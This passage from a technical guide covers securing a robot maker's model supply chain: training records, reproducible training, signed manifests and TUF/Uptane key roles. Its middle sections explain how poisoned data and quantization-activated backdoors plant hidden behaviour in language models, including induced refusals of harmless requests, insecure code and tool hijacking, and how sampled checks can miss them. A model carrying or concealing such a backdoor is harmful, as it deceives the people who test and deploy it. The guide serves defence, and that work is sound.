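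The draft would need additions to suit a robot maker. Its weights record has no field for a hash of the training code, and it defines no separate record for fine-tuning. For quantization, it lists the error introduced in each network layer and suggests rejecting files with unusually large errors. Liu and Tsai found that a small, targeted edit can evade this kind of check.

### Atlas: hardware-backed records

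A signed record can be false if the machine that writes it has been compromised. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) of Intel Labs try to make that machine harder to compromise. Their prototype uses TDX, a trusted execution environment in Intel processors. TDX isolates a virtual machine from whoever operates the computer and can produce a hardware-signed report of the software inside.

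A signing client runs alongside each stage of training. It checks the computing environment before the stage begins, tracks changes to the weights and settings during the run, and hashes every file that enters or leaves. When the stage ends, the client signs a record with a key generated inside the trusted execution environment. The record includes the hash of the earlier record for each input, which ties the new record to one account of where its inputs came from. If records were linked only by file hashes, someone with a valid key could later add a second record giving the same file a different origin.

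The client sends its records to an append-only log, which also stores known-good values for the model files and for the systems that process them. When a later stage takes in a file, a verification service checks it in three steps:

1. It checks that the expected parties signed the records and that the file's hash matches the known-good value.
2. It examines the hardware-backed report to confirm that the earlier stage ran on the expected system and performed the expected operations.
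3. It follows the chain of records back as far as the company's policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried the system on two fine-tuning jobs. In the first, they adapted a version of BERT, a language model much smaller than the example's control model, and kept records from the pretrained weights through deployment. In the second, they fine-tuned a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance, which they ran on Intel Xeon processors. They tracked its settings and training progress across versions built on two base models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B.

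Training took less than 8% longer in every test, which would add at most about 19 hours to a ten-day run. In the BERT case, most of the added time came from generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks reduced it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues describe these measurements as preliminary and plan more thorough ones. They argue that the design is secure but do not report attacking the prototype.

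Spoczynski and colleagues' argument depends on some large assumptions, namely that the log service keeps accurate known-good values, the verifiers check records properly, and the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. They leave out physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. For convenience, their prototype also puts the verification service in the same program as part of the signing client. If a company copied this arrangement, one weakness could compromise both the recording and the checking.

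GPUs are a further problem because they do almost all the arithmetic in training a model of this size. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues say that hardware support for verifying GPUs was still limited. They leave support for training across several machines to future work. The example company's records would cover how files and settings were handled much better than the calculations that produce the weights.

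Some newer GPUs have their own trusted execution environments. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) notes that these slow training, and that their guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

### Why repeating the training may not give the same weights

An alternative is to retrain the model from the recorded data, code and settings and see whether the hash matches. A similar check often works for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, came out identical when rebuilt. Retrained neural networks usually don't match, even if everyone is honest, because computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result.

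Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so nearly every addition involves rounding. A common 2-byte format can store 2,048 and 2,050 but not 2,049. If a computer adds 1 to 2,048 in this format, the result rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice has no effect. If it adds the two 1s first and then adds 2,048, it gets 2,050.

Training involves many long sums. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of threads and combines the partial results, and different types of GPU split the work differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a calculation that comes to 0 on an NVIDIA L40S and 0.0020 on an NVIDIA A100. Such differences carry over from one training step to the next, so the final hashes don't match.

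Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Each type gave the same result every time, but the three results differed. A company could therefore repeat its own training exactly if it kept a second cluster with identical hardware and software, but an outside auditor with different GPUs could not.

### Making training repeatable

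Srivastava and colleagues got matching results from different GPUs by having the trainer calculate in 8-byte numbers and round each intermediate result to 4 bytes. This usually works because the results differ only in the digits that rounding discards. Occasionally a result falls so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. In these cases, the trainer records the rounding direction and the auditor rounds the same way.

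With this method, all three types of GPU produced identical weights for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. If the final hashes differ, the trainer and auditor can search their saved hashes for the first checkpoint that differs. With 10,000 checkpoints, that takes about 14 comparisons. The auditor still has to repeat the whole run, and Srivastava and colleagues had not yet adapted the method to training across several machines.

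Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further and made every machine add in the same order. Their employer, Gensyn, has a commercial interest in verifying work done on computers it doesn't control. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 GPUs over about a month, and published the training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer, even one with a different make of processor, and should get exactly the same bits.

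This method is much slower than standard software, which processed about 5 times as much text per second on the full cluster. The difference is 6.7 times with the hashing that Donaghy and colleagues did at every step, though they expect to eliminate most of that added time by hashing on the GPU. A run that normally takes ten days would take seven to ten weeks. That is hard to justify for training a large model from scratch, but a robot maker that fine-tunes someone else's model could use the slower method for the fine-tuning alone.

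### Proving which data went into the model

Checking a random sample of steps takes much less compute than repeating the whole training run. In *SciCheck* (November 2026), the trainer divides the run into segments and records a Merkle root of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. A verifier reruns randomly chosen segments and measures how much the results differ from the recorded weights. The method tolerates small differences as floating-point noise. This tolerance needs care, because Srivastava and colleagues report that researchers had forged proofs under an earlier scheme that also allowed for such noise.

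*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any method by which a trainer can convince someone else which data produced a model. One of the paper's tests relies on a model temporarily fitting recent training examples unusually well. This test helps confirm that the model saw the declared data, but it is less useful against someone who secretly adds data, which is the greater danger to a robot maker.

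In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found that the test by Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect added data, and designed a method that can. The trainer records a short fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, and the system replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method caught nearly all data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found effective. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

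Those detection rates depend on how the attacker spreads the tampering. If the system replays a share p of the steps and the attacker falsifies k of them, the chance that it replays at least one falsified step is

1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is 1%, the chance of detection is 95% for 300 falsified steps but only 1% for a single one. Liu and Sharma spread the altered data evenly through the run, which makes it easier to catch. Their practical version also relies on a disguised program on the trainer's computer. They assume the trainer can't alter or imitate this program, though an insider with full control of the training cluster would have many opportunities to try.

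A zero-knowledge proof could avoid both the sampling and the disguised program. It shows mathematically that a calculation followed the stated rules, without revealing the private data involved. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) links such a proof to hashes of the dataset and the starting weights, which would suit a company adapting another firm's model.

The obstacle to proving training steps is the time it takes. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one step for an image model with 10 million parameters. According to Liu and Sharma, by 2025 a newer system could prove a step for a model that size in just under a second. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model could need nearly 12 minutes per step, or about 81 days for 10,000 steps.

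For now, a robot maker would probably benefit most from a second cluster with the same hardware and software but different administrators. It could replay randomly chosen parts of each fine-tuning run there and check that the hashes match exactly. The company would have to save the checkpoint where each part begins, and choose the parts only after the training cluster had signed its records.

### Poisoned data with a valid record

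A perfect chain of records shows that the listed data, code and settings produced the weights. If someone had poisoned the data before it was recorded, by adding examples designed to teach the model harmful behaviour, every hash would still match and every signature would be valid.

An attacker may need only a few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model during training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size they tested, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. The backdoor in their main experiments was fairly harmless, making the model produce gibberish when it encountered a trigger phrase.

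The example's control model falls within that range of sizes, but robot demonstrations differ from text, so the number needed could be higher or lower. If 250 were enough, they would make up 0.026% of a dataset with 970,000 demonstrations. A person checking a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 23% chance of seeing at least one, and might not recognise it.

The replay checks could also miss so few examples if the attacker left them out of the declared dataset. Each training step for Donaghy and colleagues' model used about 4.7 million tokens, or pieces of text, so 250 documents would easily fit in one step. If they were all in one step, replaying 1% of the steps would miss them 99% of the time, although one step might not be enough to teach the model the backdoor.

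A company that retrains on recordings from its own fleet has 2,000 more places where bad data can enter. An intruder who controls one robot might be able to upload demonstrations that look normal and carry that robot's valid signature, and the dataset record would list them correctly. Sharif's draft includes a field for poison-screening results, but a signed entry with zero suspicious documents shows only that the signer reported finding none.

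Someone can also prepare weights that behave well until the company quantizes them. Sharif cites research in which this kind of attack succeeded 88.7% of the time and passed standard security checks. Repeating the conversion would not expose the attack, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge, because nobody tampered with the conversion itself. This is another reason to finish any conversion before testing.

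If someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the company can search the records for its hash, list every checkpoint and release descended from it, and find out which robots are running any of them. Without the records, the company would have to suspect every model it had trained since the bad data arrived.

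## Deciding which exact files count as known-good

The training records identify one set of files, and someone then has to decide whether those files may run on 2,000 robots. The decision covers the weights, stats.json and several other small files.

### What belongs in the manifest

The manifest should list every file that can change what the robot does:

| Item | What it does | What an altered copy could do |
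|---|---|---|
| Weights | hold what the model has learned | change any behaviour |
| Architecture configuration | sets the model's layers and the precision at which it runs | run the weights at a precision nobody tested |
| Tokenizer | turns written instructions into numbers | turn one instruction into another |
| Sensor normalisation values | scale readings on their way into the model | make an obstacle seem farther away |
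| Action scaling | turns the model's outputs into distances and angles | make every movement larger |
| Speed and force limits | cap the commands sent to the motors | remove the cap |
| Adapters | add small sets of weights for a particular task | override the main model in chosen situations |
| Loading code | assembles these parts and runs the model | skip or replace any of them |

The robot should reject a release folder that contains any file the manifest doesn't list. Some loading software automatically applies an adapter if it finds one in the folder, so an attacker could change the model's behaviour by adding a file without altering any of the listed ones.

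Some settings, such as the exact angle of a camera, differ from robot to robot, so one hash in the manifest can't cover every robot's settings file. The manifest can instead set the permitted range for each value, and the technician who calibrates a robot can sign that robot's file.

### How a two-digit edit changes a movement

Many control models output numbers between −1 and 1, which the robot's software converts into real movements. OpenVLA uses a rule of this form, where a is the model's output and low and high come from the file of scaling values:

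movement = low + (a + 1) / 2 × (high − low)

Suppose that for forward movement, low is −0.02 metres and high is 0.02 metres per control step. Someone swaps the last two digits of high, making it 0.20.

| Model's output | Movement with the correct file | Movement with the altered file |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 cm back | 2 cm back |
| 0 | none | 9 cm forward |
| 0.5 | 1 cm forward | 14.5 cm forward |
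| 1 | 2 cm forward | 20 cm forward |

An output of 0 should keep the arm still, but with the altered stats.json and five control steps per second, the arm moves forward at 45 cm per second. The weights' hash still matches, so only checking the hash of stats.json detects the edit.

A speed limit of 25 cm per second would slow the arm but not stop it. The limits belong in the manifest too, although it is safer to enforce them in a separate controller that a model update can't modify.

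### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A robot maker can use an existing manifest format. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool in April 2025 that signs models of any size and file type. That June, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published the tool's format as a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that an OMS signature file contains the manifest and one digital signature that covers all of it. The signature is detached, meaning it sits in a separate file, so the signer doesn't have to modify the model.

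One signature over the whole manifest is safer than a signature on each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that separate signatures let people mix and match signed files. Someone could combine this month's weights with last year's action scaling, and every signature would still be valid. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting a model's config.json file made verification fail.

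The signer can use a plain key pair, a certificate, a key held in a hardware device, or Sigstore's service, which issues a short-lived certificate tied to a login. The file list is the same in each case, so a robot maker that already stores its public key on its robots can keep using that key.

The latest version of the tool appears to be 1.1.1, which Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) dates to 10 October 2025. IBM's instructions still specified it in late November 2026. The main adopters publish models for others to download:

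- NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.
- IBM began signing its Granite language models with version 4.0.
- Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting the format, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project.

IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls model signing experimental and warns of breaking changes, so a robot maker should test each new version of the tool before relying on it. Since Granite 5.0, IBM has used certificates that trace back to DigiCert, and it tells users which certificate fingerprints to expect. A robot maker that doesn't check the fingerprints is trusting every signer DigiCert has certified, which included an attacker in April 2026.

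According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0 of the command-line tool could report success after a failed verification. Version 1.0.1 fixed this bug, which the one-byte test suggested for failures like Notepad++'s would have exposed. *Releases* also lists an option, added in version 1.1.0, to ignore files not listed in the manifest. A robot maker should leave that option off because it would let an extra adapter through.

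### Tying approval to test results

NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so the signature can't reveal a change made between testing and signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing as early as possible.

The example company could close the gap as follows:

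1. Before testing starts, a machine that the testers control hashes every file and writes the manifest. The hash of the manifest then identifies the candidate.
2. The test robots check the files against that manifest every time they load the model.
3. The lead tester signs a report that names the manifest hash.
4. The release system accepts the candidate only if it has the approvers' signatures on the manifest and a signed report of a pass for the same manifest hash.

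The signed report might look like this, with invented results:

```
subject:         release-v12 manifest    sha256 5be2
predicate type:  test-result
predicate:
  test suite:    warehouse-tests-31      sha256 c417
  hardware:      arm type B, control board 4
  trials:        2,000 run, 1,988 passed
  safety stops:  40 of 40 passed
  decision:      pass
signer:          lead tester
```

If an engineer then corrects a single value in stats.json, the manifest hash changes and the report no longer applies. This will annoy people when the correction is trivial. The company can define a shorter set of tests for small changes, but it shouldn't let anyone carry the old results over by hand.

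Recording the hash at the start also makes repeated attempts visible. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a team that runs the test ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one pass. If every attempt is recorded under the same hash, the approver can see the failures as well as any pass.

Besides claims about a file's integrity and origin, CoSAI's design allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as a test score, and other organisations can add their own. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean, a contributor to the signing tool, argues for keeping these additional claims outside the model's signature. If the signature covered the file that holds them, adding a later audit to that file would invalidate the signature. The recipient's policy can specify which claims must be present and who must have signed them.

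That policy should require a report that the tests passed, not just the absence of a failure report, because an intruder in the storage system can delete a failure report but needs the tester's key to forge a passing one.

### Who should approve

The training team should confirm that the candidate is the model it meant to submit, but it shouldn't be able to approve a release alone. Its members often work to a deadline and are likely to test for the problems they already thought of during training. An intruder who takes over a training account, or a dishonest member of the team, could also produce and approve a harmful model.

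For the example company, a reasonable minimum is approval from a tester who ran the evaluation and a safety engineer who read the results, neither of whom reports to the head of training. The safety engineer has to be free to say no, which depends more on management than on cryptography. If an AI agent recommends releases, as in RoboLineage, its recommendation shouldn't count as either approval.

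### Why a converted file needs its own tests

The example company rounds its weights to 2 bytes before testing, so the testers work with the files that the robots will run. If it later quantized the model to 4 bits per weight to fit a cheaper board, the file would shrink from 14 GB to about 3.5 GB, and every weight would differ slightly from the one the testers approved.

Compiling, which rearranges a model's calculations for a particular chip, also produces new files. NVIDIA's TensorRT compiler times several ways of doing each calculation and keeps the fastest, so two builds on the same type of board can differ.

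Some software quantizes weights as it loads them, so the robot runs untested weights even though the file on disk still matches its approved hash. One line in a configuration file can turn this on, which is a good reason to include the configuration and loading code in the manifest.

Quantization usually reduces a language model's accuracy only slightly, but it is still risky for a company to test the original and run only a quick check on the converted copy. In the attack mentioned earlier, the weights behave well until someone quantizes them.

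### Backdoors that appear only after quantization

The attack exploits rounding. Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest tenth. The attacker trains a harmful model in which one weight is 0.34, which rounds to 0.3, as would any value between 0.25 and 0.35. The attacker then trains the model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its rounding range, and this weight ends up at 0.26. The model is now harmless at full precision. When someone quantizes it, this weight still rounds to 0.3, most of the others also round to the harmful model's values, and the bad behaviour reappears.

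The 2021 paper *Qu-ANTI-zation* first showed this on image classifiers, which are simpler models. A planted backdoor worked 9–29% of the time at full precision and 96–100% of the time after 4-bit quantization.

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the attack to GGUF, a popular family of formats for running language models on ordinary computers. GGUF's most common methods choose the rounding scale for a whole group of weights together, so the attacker can't calculate the exact safe range for each one. Egashira and colleagues instead estimated the ranges from the difference between each weight and its quantized value. They tried three kinds of harmful behaviour on Llama 3.1 8B, a model close in size to the example's control model. With one common 4-bit format, the results were:

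| Measure | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention a planted brand name | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

At full precision, the attacked model wrote safer code than the original and scored almost the same on a general knowledge test, so someone comparing the two might well have preferred it. A single attacked model could target nine GGUF formats at once. Across those formats, between 11% and 44% of its code samples were free of detected flaws. The 88.7% that Sharif gives as a success rate is a difference between two scores, as it matches the drop from 100% secure code to the lowest of those results, 11.3% in one 3-bit format.

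An attacker doesn't need to change the main weights, so the main model's hash would still match the known-good value. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained malicious adapters that respond to the rounding errors from quantizing an untampered model. In the test most like robot control, an adapter had to choose which software function to call. On the targeted requests, it never chose the attacker's function at full precision, but it did so 88–98% of the time under five 4-bit quantization methods. With settings not seen in training, the rate was between 33% and 96%.

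None of these experiments involved a robot, so we can't infer from them how often the attack would succeed on one. But control models such as OpenVLA are built from the same kinds of language and image networks, so it would be unwise to assume they are immune. The example company's rounding from 4 bytes to 2 should give an attacker much less room than 4-bit quantization. Egashira and colleagues found that the usable range roughly halves with each extra bit. In Li and colleagues' tests of an 8-bit method, the attack succeeded only 12–16% of the time.

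Li and colleagues propose running the same inputs through the model before and after quantization and counting the cases in which an acceptable decision became unacceptable. If quantization fixes 20 errors in 1,000 trials and introduces 20 new ones, the overall score stays the same, but the rate of new failures is 2%. The defender sets a limit on this rate for each group of inputs and rejects the model if any group exceeds its limit. A robot maker could make "person within reach" one group and set its limit at zero.

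The check works only if the test inputs include the situation the attacker chose. If that situation occurs once in 10,000 scenes, a random sample of 1,000 scenes has about a 10% chance of including it. Egashira and colleagues also tested adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which restored the Llama model's original level of code security. Too much noise made the model worse, and the right amount varied between models. Adding noise also changes the weights' hash, so the company would have to add it before testing.

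### Three policies for converted files

A company can convert the weights itself, let each robot convert them, or forbid conversion after approval:

| Policy | What the robot compares | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert centrally and hash each variant | the converted files with an approved hash | testers can test exactly what runs | every variant needs its own tests |
| Convert on the robot and sign a record | the original files with an approved hash | one download suits every type of board | usually nobody has tested the result |
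| Forbid conversion | the original files with an approved hash | one set of files to test and track | every robot needs a board that can run them |

NVIDIA already handles variants centrally. Its *Model Signature Verification* describes how each hardware-specific version of a model gets its own release tag and signature. CoSAI likewise says that a producer must sign every quantized or otherwise derived model. If the example company had three types of board and two levels of precision, it would have to test and store six variants, which is a reason to keep the number small.

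When a robot converts the weights itself, Sharif's draft offers a suitable record, containing the hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the conversion tool. The company can use it later to find out which robots used a faulty tool. But an intruder who controls the robot could sign a false record, just as an intruder on the conversion server could, and even an accurate record shows only that the conversion took place.

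If the conversion tool always produces identical bytes on the same type of board, the company can convert one copy, test it, and require every robot's converted file to have the same hash. The robots then download less and still run tested files. If the tool's output varies, 2,000 robots could produce 2,000 different hashes, and the company would have no known-good hash to compare them with.

For most fleets, the best choice is to forbid conversion if all the robots can run the tested files, and to convert centrally otherwise. Conversion on the robot makes sense only with a tool that gives repeatable results.

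### Robots that keep learning

A robot that trains on its own experience changes its weights after approval. If all 2,000 robots did this every night, the fleet would produce 2,000 new sets of weights a day. No team could test them all, so none of their hashes could count as known-good in the sense used so far.

The company can keep the main weights fixed and confine local learning to an adapter. The robot can still check the main weights against the approved hash, and deleting the adapter returns the robot to a tested state. Li and colleagues' results show why the company shouldn't assume the adapter is harmless just because it is small.

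It is safer for robots to collect experience locally and send it, or the adapters they trained, back to the company. The company combines and tests the results, then releases whatever passes to the fleet as an ordinary update. Each robot improves more slowly, but it only runs files that the company has tested.

Some tasks may need faster adaptation, such as adjusting to a worn gripper. For these, the company would approve a learning process instead of a file. It could approve and hash the training code, limit how far the adapter may move from its starting values, run a fixed set of tests on the robot before each switch, and have the robot sign a record of the result. This is weaker than a hash comparison because the robot is testing itself. The company should allow it only where separate speed and force limits would keep a bad update from hurting anyone.

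### What the law requires

Three sets of rules apply directly to software versions and integrity. The dates below come from the laws as published, but legislators can change these dates, so a manufacturer should check the current text.

| Law | Covers | Relevant requirement | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | road vehicles, trailers and some farm vehicles | a register of software versions with data for checking their integrity | in force since January 2021; the EU has applied it to new road vehicles of all types since July 2024 |
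| EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | machinery sold in the EU, including most robots | the machine must identify its safety-relevant software and collect evidence of changes | applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) | most products that connect to a device or network | protection of programs, data and settings against unauthorised changes | incident reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |

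UN Regulation 156 comes closest to requiring known-good hashes. It gives hash values as an example of the integrity data that manufacturers must keep for each software version. It applies to a self-driving delivery van that needs vehicle approval, but not to a warehouse robot arm.

The Machinery Regulation will matter more to the example company. A machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and its maker must enable a log of safety software versions that goes back five years. The manufacturer can argue that a control model's weights aren't safety software if a separate controller prevents every dangerous movement, but that argument fails if people near the robot rely on the model to notice them. The regulation also forbids machines with self-evolving behaviour from acting beyond their defined task and movement space, which affects any robot that learns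 locally.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires protection against tampering but lets manufacturers choose the method. Its reporting duty already covers products that were on the market before the main rules apply. A company must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a severe incident that affects its robots' security, and a tampered update could well be one. Sharif claims in a draft that signing each of a model's outputs would provide the security properties the Act requires, but this is Sharif's own interpretation, and such signatures wouldn't protect an update before installation.

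None of the three laws requires a robot to compare its weights with a hash before running them. A version number may be enough to identify the software, but someone can swap a file without changing the version number, so the company should also have each robot report its manifest hash.

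## Dividing signing authority and recovering from a stolen key

After two people approve a manifest, each robot has to get the manifest's hash from a source it can trust. It also has to detect whether someone is hiding a newer release, and stop trusting a signing key that a thief has copied. Using one key for all of this is unsafe. The key used to sign responses to robots' hourly requests has to be on a connected server, where an intruder is most likely to reach it. The company may need the key for approving weights only once a month, so it can keep that key in a safe.

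*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) found that update systems at the time generally trusted a single key, and that many had no secure way to revoke it if it was stolen. The paper introduced The Update Framework (TUF), which splits signing authority among four roles to limit the damage from a stolen key.

### The four roles

Each role signs its own small metadata file, which describes the release without containing it. The example company might set them up like this:

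| Role | What its file contains | Where the keys are | Signatures needed | File expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | the valid public keys for all four roles | offline | 3 of 5 | 1 year |
| Targets | the hash and size of each approved file | offline | both approvers | 6 months |
| Snapshot | the current version number of every targets file | online | 1 | 1 week |
| Timestamp | the hash of the current snapshot file | online | 1 | 1 day |

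An offline key is one that nobody can reach from the update server, such as a key on a hardware token in a locked drawer. TUF forbids online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust to decide which files they may install.

Every robot leaves the factory with a copy of the root file and uses it to look up the other keys. To check for an update, the robot downloads the small timestamp file. If the snapshot's hash in that file has changed, the robot downloads the new snapshot. If the snapshot lists a higher version number for the targets file, the robot downloads that file too and reads the new manifest's hash from it. The robot downloads the 14 GB of weights only after it has this hash.

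The targets role can also delegate signing authority for certain files to another set of keys. A company that buys its gripper software from a supplier could let the supplier sign only that software.

### Attacks that use genuine signatures

An attacker without any keys can still do harm with files the company signed. TUF's *Security* page lists the main ways to do this.

In a rollback attack, the attacker sends a robot an older release than the one it has. Suppose release 11 sometimes failed to slow the arm near a person, and release 12 fixed that. Release 11's signatures are still valid. To block the attack, the robot stores the highest version number it has accepted in each metadata file and rejects anything lower.

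A freeze attack hides the new release instead. The attacker intercepts a robot's requests and keeps replying with last month's metadata, so a robot running release 11 never receives notice of release 12. Version numbers don't expose the attack, because nothing the robot receives is older than what it already has. The robot can detect it from the timestamp file's expiry date, and raise an alarm when the file is more than a day old.

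A mix-and-match attack combines genuine files that were never released together. For example, an attacker could pair release 12 of the control model, which gives distances in millimetres, with the previous arm software, which reads them as centimetres. Listing all of a release's files in one manifest prevents this, but the arm software may come from another team with its own targets file. The snapshot therefore lists the current version of every targets file, and the robot rejects any other combination.

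A fast-forward attack requires a stolen snapshot or timestamp key. The attacker signs a file with a very large version number, and the robot then rejects every genuine update as out of date. Under TUF, the company recovers by replacing the stolen key through the root role. The robot then discards the version numbers it stored under the old key.

None of this stops an attacker from blocking the network, and TUF only ensures that the robot detects it. The robot should keep running its approved weights when metadata expires, since otherwise anyone who could cut its connection for a day could shut the robot down.

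Expiry checks also depend on the robot's clock. If someone sets it back a month, old metadata looks current, and if someone sets it forward, the robot rejects valid metadata. Uptane's deployment guide recommends authenticated network time and advises against civilian GPS, because attackers often fake its signals.

### Two repositories that must agree

TUF is designed for devices that should all get the same files, but a robot maker wants to send a release to one robot, then to fifty, then to the rest, and different boards may need different variants. An automated server with online keys has to make those choices many times a day, but the company doesn't want that server to be able to approve weights.

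Uptane, a version of TUF for road vehicles, solves this with two repositories. The image repository holds metadata for every valid file, and people sign its targets file with offline keys. The director repository holds an inventory of vehicles, and an automated process signs instructions for each one with online keys. A vehicle installs a file only if the director's instructions match the image repository's metadata. Uptane's standard mentions drones and other connected devices as other possible uses, and the design does not require a road vehicle.

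In the example fleet, an update would go as follows:

1. The robot sends the director a signed report of the software it is running.
2. The director checks the report against its inventory, picks a release for that robot and signs an instruction with the release's hash.
3. The robot checks the director's signatures, version numbers and expiry dates.
4. It makes the same checks on the image repository's metadata and looks up the release there.
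5. It compares the hash and size in the two sets of metadata. If they differ, it stops and reports the mismatch.
6. It downloads the files, from any server, and compares their hashes with the approved ones.

This is full verification. The image repository's targets file is the list of known-good hashes, and the director can choose from the list but can't add to it.

Like the signature and hash checks, the two repositories need separate administrators and logins. The director should not automatically offer whatever appears in the image repository, because an attacker with the approvers' keys could then send out a harmful release without the director's keys. Instead, a person should enter each new hash into the director's inventory after comparing it with the signed test report.

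### What each stolen key is worth

The table covers the case where the robots perform full verification and the attacker can also intercept their traffic. In this case, the director has the same 3-of-5 root as the image repository, and the director's other files expire after one day.

| What the attacker has | What they can do |
|---|---|
| No keys | block updates, which the robots notice within about a day |
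| Director's timestamp key | hide a new release for about a day, until the director's other files expire |
| Image repository's snapshot and timestamp keys | make updates fail, for example with a fast-forward attack |
| All the director's online keys | withhold updates, skip the staged release, or choose any approved release that the robots still allow |
| One approver's key | nothing |
| Both approvers' keys | approve harmful weights, which no robot will install unless the attacker can also publish them and the director selects them |
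| All online keys in both repositories | everything in the rows above except approving weights |
| Both approvers' keys and all online keys | install any weights on any robot |
| Two image root keys | nothing |
| Three image root keys | replace every key in the image repository, including the approvers' |
| Three image root keys and the director's online keys | install any weights, and lock the company out |

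The director's online keys are the ones an intruder is most likely to get. An attacker who holds them can roll robots back to release 11 if the robots haven't been configured to reject it. Uptane therefore gives each image a release counter protected by the offline keys, and a robot rejects any image with a lower counter than its current image.

The company has to decide when to raise the counter. If it raises it at every release, it can't go back to an earlier model without fetching the offline keys. If it never raises it, an attacker who controls the director can choose any release ever approved. Uptane's guide recommends raising it whenever a vehicle must not return to earlier versions. For the fleet, that would mean leaving the counter alone if release 12 only picks up boxes faster, and raising it if release 12 fixes a danger to people.

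### Why partial verification is weaker

Some small processors in vehicles can check only one signature in a reasonable time. Uptane lets them use partial verification, which checks only the director's targets file and ignores the image repository. Anyone who steals the online key that signs this file and can send messages on the vehicle's internal network can then install anything on those processors. Uptane's guide says partial verification provides no truly secure way to cancel a stolen key, because these processors don't read the root file.

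A robot's main computer can run a 7-billion-parameter model, so it has ample power for full verification. The weak point is more likely to be the small controller that enforces speed and force limits. With partial verification, an intruder on the director server would be one step away from removing those limits. If the controller can't perform full verification, the company should restrict it to updates that a technician installs by cable.

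### A 3-of-5 threshold

With threshold signing, a release or a root file is valid only if at least *m* of *n* key holders have signed it. For example, if five people each hold one of the company's five root keys and three must sign, a thief who copies two keys cannot produce a valid root file.

Suppose Ana leaves the company without returning her token and Ben's token breaks. Carla, Dev and Eli can still sign, but all three must be available. They should immediately sign a new root file that removes Ana's and Ben's keys and adds two new ones. Under TUF's rules, a robot accepts the new file if three keys from the old list and three from the new list have signed it. Carla, Dev and Eli are on both lists, so their signatures are enough. If Carla's token had broken before they did this, the company could never have changed the root again, so it is wiser to replace a key after the first loss than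 to wait for a second.

Lost and stolen keys call for the same repair, but theft is more urgent. If Ana's token was lost in a river, an attacker still needs three other keys, whereas an attacker who has copied Ana's and Ben's keys needs only one more.

A threshold has to guard against both theft and loss. If each key independently has a 1% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss before anyone replaces it (both invented numbers), the results are:

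| Rule | Thief can sign | Company can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | almost never | 23% |

Requiring all five keys is extremely safe against thieves but locks the company out almost a quarter of the time. Uptane's guide suggests requiring at least 5 of 8 keys for the root role and 3 of 4 for the image repository's targets role. It says using several keys for the director's online roles has no benefit, since an intruder on that server could use all of them.

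The numbers in the table are too optimistic if the keys or their holders share a weakness. For example, five tokens kept in the same safe can be stolen together. In the $1.4 billion cryptocurrency theft mentioned earlier, several people had to approve the transaction, but the altered software hid from each of them what they were signing. Each key holder should therefore compute the manifest's hash on a separate machine before signing.

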